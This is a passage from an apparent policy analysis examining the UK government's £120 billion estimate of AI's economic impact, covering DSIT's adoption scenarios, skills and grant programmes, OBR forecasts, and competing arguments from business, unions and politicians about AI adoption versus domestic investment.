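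Officials had known the lower range for a year by then, so it could have influenced them earlier, but it did not make them more cautious. A month after DSIT first published the range, the government announced an expansion of BridgeAI in its 2025 Budget. DSIT's January explainer was written to promote a training programme that ministers had just enlarged. In the October 2026 Budget, Koopman reports, the Treasury made the case for AI by citing the OECD growth rates behind the £120 billion estimate.

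The government's emphasis changed. The Action Plan had used the £400 billion figure, but the January progress report gives no figure for AI's effect on the whole economy. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, describes the June package as a deliberate shift "from ambition to adoption" in its analysis, *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026). In the policy paper behind that package, the government uses DSIT's range to argue that firms should use AI more deeply.

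The £120 billion estimate depends on adoption, so it suits ministers' argument for adopting AI faster. But they had already set the goal of making the UK the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, which gave them another reason to make that argument. Outside government, the lower figure has not replaced the higher ones, and techUK still promotes its AI work with the £550 billion that Public First estimated for Microsoft.

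### How much faster adoption is worth

The best argument for adoption policy in DSIT's calculation is the gap of about £85 billion between the slow and rapid scenarios, whose adoption rates in 2030 differ by less than eight percentage points. If a government could move the country from the slow scenario to the rapid one for a few hundred million pounds, few uses of the money would be better.

Only the rapid scenario includes the extra software, however, so part of that gap is not due to adoption. When the software is the same, the OECD growth rates are almost proportional to the rise in adoption, so the two missing combinations can be estimated. These estimates are illustrations, not government figures.

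| Extra output in 2030 | Slow adoption | Rapid adoption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 models alone | £55 billion | £94 billion | £39 billion |
| 2023 models with extra software | £82 billion | £141 billion | £59 billion |

Faster adoption accounts for between £39 billion and £59 billion of the gap, depending on the software assumed. The higher figure is now the better guide because firms can already buy the kind of software it assumes. British policy has little influence over the rest of the gap, since much of the software comes from foreign companies.

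Even the £59 billion figure does not measure what a policy would add. The OECD economists based their adoption paths on the adoption of earlier technologies, not on a comparison of countries that did and did not subsidise AI. The UK could follow the rapid path without any new programme, or the slow path even with several.

To value a programme, officials would need to know how many firms adopt AI because of it. Suppose BridgeAI gives grants to 100 firms, 80 of which would have bought the same tools anyway. The programme has caused 20 adoptions, although its annual report could truthfully list 100. If the grants led the other 80 firms to buy their tools a year sooner than planned, the country gains only one year of extra output from them.

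DSIT's formula makes it very easy for a programme to look worthwhile. In the medium scenario, each additional percentage point of firms using AI in their core functions adds about £6 billion to output in 2030. The £100 million BridgeAI fund would therefore match its cost in extra output within a year if it led one firm in 6,000 to adopt AI in this way, assuming those firms were of average size. If each adopter gained only a fifth as much, which would bring the total close to the OBR's forecast, about one firm in 1,200 would need to adopt AI because of the fund.

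Cutting the estimate of AI's total effect by 80% still leaves a target that sounds achievable. The decision to offer a grant depends far more on how many firms it would persuade to adopt AI, which DSIT's calculation doesn't estimate. Counting only extra output also overstates the benefit, because firms spend their own money and time to adopt AI.

### What holds firms back

The June policy paper has better evidence on what limits AI adoption than the £120 billion calculation does. It cites the government's own research, in which 71% of firms named a lack of identified uses as a barrier to adopting AI and 60% named limited skills. Costs, ethical concerns and unclear rules also put firms off. The paper adds that the best-managed firms are roughly ten times as likely to adopt AI as others.

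A firm that doesn't know what to use AI for will not benefit much from a nearby data centre. In techUK's summary of the sector plans, a shortage of computing power is mainly a problem for life sciences, although smaller creative businesses also report poor access to infrastructure. Most sectors have problems with skills, leadership and data, are uncertain about rules, and find it difficult to turn a trial into everyday use.

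The policy paper also reports that sector-specific programmes have tended to do more than economy-wide ones, and that firms learn well from similar firms. This supports some of the choices in the June package, such as a library of proven uses and a competition to find good examples. But the paper does not estimate how much any of them would raise adoption, so officials can use the evidence to choose between designs, but not to decide how much to spend.

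The number of adopters would also be a poor measure of success. A programme that gave every small business a chatbot could double the adoption rate in the ONS survey but barely change the rate in DSIT's formula.

### Data centres and British AI companies

DSIT's formula has no term for data centres or AI companies. The £120 billion estimate includes the whole gain when an engineering firm in Leeds adopts an American model running in Ireland, but it would not change if a Cambridge start-up sold £1 billion of AI software to customers in Germany.

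The estimate is therefore not evidence for or against most government spending on AI infrastructure. A data centre would affect the result only if it led British firms to adopt AI faster. That could happen if computing power became scarce or if a hospital could not legally send its data abroad, but most firms can already buy AI services over the internet. The supercomputer at the centre of the AI Hardware Plan will cost £750 million and should start work in 2030, too late to add much to output that year.

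Data centres do contribute to output directly. The UK government credits the five Growth Zones with more than 15,000 jobs. At DSIT's average of about £77,000 of GVA per worker, those jobs would produce about £1.2 billion a year. Data centres contain a lot of expensive equipment, so the true figure per worker could be much higher. At five times the average, the total would be about £6 billion a year, as much as one more percentage point of adoption adds in DSIT's medium scenario.

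The £28.2 billion of investment is money that companies spend over several years, much of it probably on imported chips, while the £120 billion is extra output in a single year, so the two figures should not be compared.

A better economic argument for British suppliers is that they could keep some of firms' spending on AI in the UK. DSIT's formula does not subtract what firms pay for AI. If foreign suppliers charged a fifth of what British firms gained, the central estimate would fall from £117 billion to about £94 billion, because imported services do not count as UK output. However, £500 million of public investment is very little for competing with the leading American companies.

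### The skills programme's assumed benefit

AI Skills Boost is the one programme for which the UK government has published a benefit in pounds. The calculation takes one line:

*10 million workers × about £77,000 × 1% = over £7.5 billion a year*

The first number is a target, the second comes from official statistics, and the third is an assumption, which the explainer introduces with the words "if we cautiously assume". The explainer calls the result highly uncertain. A gain of 0.1% per worker would be worth about £770 million a year, and a gain of 3% about £23 billion. The government has not published any measurement of the programme's effect that would rule out either gain.

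One per cent is a reasonable guess. Someone who works 1,600 hours a year would need to save 16 hours, or about 20 minutes a week, and use them productively. People in the training study by Public First and Google estimated that they saved far more.

The explainer cites IMF research in which AI skills are associated with 7.5–8% higher wages within the same occupation. The 1% looks modest by comparison, but people with AI skills may also be more able or ambitious than their colleagues, in which case employers would pay them more anyway. The skills that earn a premium may also take much longer to learn than those taught in an introductory online course.

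The other two numbers are less certain than they look. The programme aims to give priority to workers who most need help, and if they produce half as much as the average worker, the benefit halves. Progress towards 10 million is hard to judge because the government has reported completed courses rather than people, so someone who took three courses would count three times. Its partners had recorded 1,001,147 completed courses by January 2026, and the total had passed 1.7 million by April. The January total also includes the partner companies' own employees and advanced courses for machine learning engineers.

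Adding the £7.5 billion to the £120 billion would double-count at least some output, because training is one of the ways firms reach the adoption rates in DSIT's scenarios.

The government could replace the assumption with a measurement by offering a course to some firms or regions, chosen at random, six months before others and comparing the two groups' output in the meantime. The explainer includes a commitment to monitor the programme "to more accurately measure economic returns", but it doesn't describe a method.

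The new AI Economics Institute could do such work. Its chair is Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Acemoglu, and it will receive £23 million over three years, according to Stan. More than 30 firms have agreed to give it summary data on how they use AI. These firms volunteered, so they are probably keener on AI than most, and comparing them with other firms would not by itself show how AI had affected them. techUK stresses that the institute will not set policy, so ministers will not have to act on its findings.

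### What the OBR counted

In October 2026, the OBR gave three reasons for changes to its medium-term forecast of potential output, the amount the economy can produce without pushing up inflation: stronger recent growth, slightly higher business investment and lower migration. Their effects roughly cancel out. The OBR did not name any AI measure among the reasons, and it left its forecast for total factor productivity growth unchanged from March, before both the June package and the Chancellor's plan.

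This does not mean the OBR thinks the policies will fail. It also judged that the Employment Rights Act 2025 would probably reduce potential output, but made no adjustment because the size of the effect was too uncertain. An AI programme whose benefit rests on an assumed 1% would have trouble meeting the same standard of certainty.

The Chancellor pays for AI policies now, but the OBR's forecast won't include any benefit from them until the OBR sees a reason to expect more growth. This gives the Treasury a reason to measure the effect of its programmes, because good evidence of extra output could eventually improve the forecast that limits what it can spend.

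### The case for putting adoption first

Many business groups think the UK should worry less about building AI and more about using it. The British Chambers of Commerce suggests in the introduction to a November 2026 collection of 29 essays that becoming one of the best adopters of AI may matter more to the UK than developing the most powerful models. In one of the essays, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the research company Evident, calls adoption a race the UK can win. The UK government says that most of the benefits of earlier technologies went to those who adopted them most effectively rather than to their developers.

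DSIT's numbers fit this view almost inevitably, because adoption is the only factor in the formula that policy could change. A model that included AI companies' profits might have produced a different ranking.

Supporters of adoption also disagree about what to do. Raoul Ruparel of BCG calls for "depth over speed" in the title of one essay, which fits BCG's finding that firms gain far more when they redesign their work around AI. Two software executives focus on the state's role. Stephen Kelly of Cirata wants British organisations and the government to buy more from innovative firms, while Ed de Minckwitz of ServiceNow thinks the state should start with its own systems. These proposals have very different costs, and the £120 billion estimate is no basis for choosing between them.

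Firms that responded to the Budget asked for clear guidelines as well as money. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI, welcomed the spending on security but told Callegari (2026), in *Autumn Budget 2026*, that businesses need clear guidelines because adoption has outpaced governance. His company would benefit from stricter guidelines, but the government's own research also lists unclear rules among the barriers to adoption.

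Unions have a formal role in the adoption policy. Mike Clancy, general secretary of the union Prospect, co-chairs the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, which was due to publish its first report this autumn. The policy paper argues that firms adopt technology faster and more effectively when they involve their workers. The £120 billion estimate does not show whether the extra output will reach employees as pay or come with fewer jobs, which is what matters most to them. According to techUK, there was still no causal evidence in June that AI was affecting entry-level hiring on a large scale.

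### The case for investing more at home

Technology executives conclude instead that Britain needs a full strategy for its own AI industry. Two days before the Budget, they warned Healey that the country could otherwise become dangerously dependent on foreign companies (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). A week earlier, Narayan had been warned that the UK risked becoming a "high value AI customer" unless ministers invested in domestic firms (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*). Narayan has since made much the same argument, saying the UK "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

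Many of those who argue for funding domestic AI suppliers would receive the money, but dependence on foreign AI is a real risk. In the IMF's model of the UK, more expensive foreign AI removed most of the gain over five years. A country with its own suppliers would be better protected if prices rose or another government restricted access.

The same result is also a reason for the government not to push firms towards British AI that is worse or more expensive, since that would cause the loss it wanted to prevent. It could avoid this problem by investing in companies or paying for research instead of requiring firms to buy British.

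Others want more investment in people. Rigby (2026) argues in *Closing the AI skills gap is an £80 billion opportunity* that too few businesses have the workforce to use AI well, and cites the Learning and Work Institute's estimate, made with the Rigby Foundation, of the gain by 2035. One of the Chambers' essays, by Nisreen Ameen of the University of Reading, is titled *Britain's AI problem is not adoption. It is capability*.

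Google's *How AI can bring new opportunity in the UK* used the older £400 billion figure to argue for investment in infrastructure and skills.

Advocates of more public spending on AI can cite a large estimate as evidence of how much the country stands to gain, or a smaller one as evidence that it is likely to miss out on some of that gain. If they would ask for more money in either case, their argument does not really depend on the estimate. A better argument would identify something that private investors will not pay for, such as security research or data that many firms could share, and explain what public money would add.

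### The case for relying less on AI

Business groups and ministers mostly assume that AI will be central to growth. The case for relying on AI less rests on the lowest estimates, such as Acemoglu's and the OBR's. The OBR does not recommend policies, but a Chancellor who took its forecast seriously would look elsewhere for most of the country's growth.

To some extent Healey is already doing so. The opening overview of HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) promises growth through cheaper energy, more local control and support for entrepreneurs, and does not mention AI. But Healey told Parliament that the need for the state to act was nowhere clearer than in AI, and the Budget gave AI more than £700 million although there was little money to spare.

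The Conservatives did not call for less reliance on AI in the exchange that produced the £120 billion figure. Spencer questioned the evidence for the £400 billion figure but proposed no alternative policy. Ed Vaizey, a former Conservative digital minister, argues in the Chambers' collection that the country should turn its strengths in technology into wider adoption, which is close to the government's position. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, is more concerned with the conditions for success and wants effective regulation, more control over the technology the country depends on, and benefits that reach beyond a few firms, sectors and places.

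Low estimates are a weaker argument against AI spending than they seem. Even if AI added only £20 billion to output in 2030, a cheap programme that brought some of that gain forward could be worth funding. The low estimates could also be wrong, because AI has improved much faster than researchers have gathered evidence on how it affects firms' productivity.

The lower figure gives the government a reason to prefer policies that would be useful anyway. Better management, cleaner data and cheaper electricity would help firms even if AI disappointed, and would let them benefit sooner if AI met expectations. Specialised chips and data centres are riskier because most of their value depends on strong demand for AI arriving before the equipment becomes obsolete.
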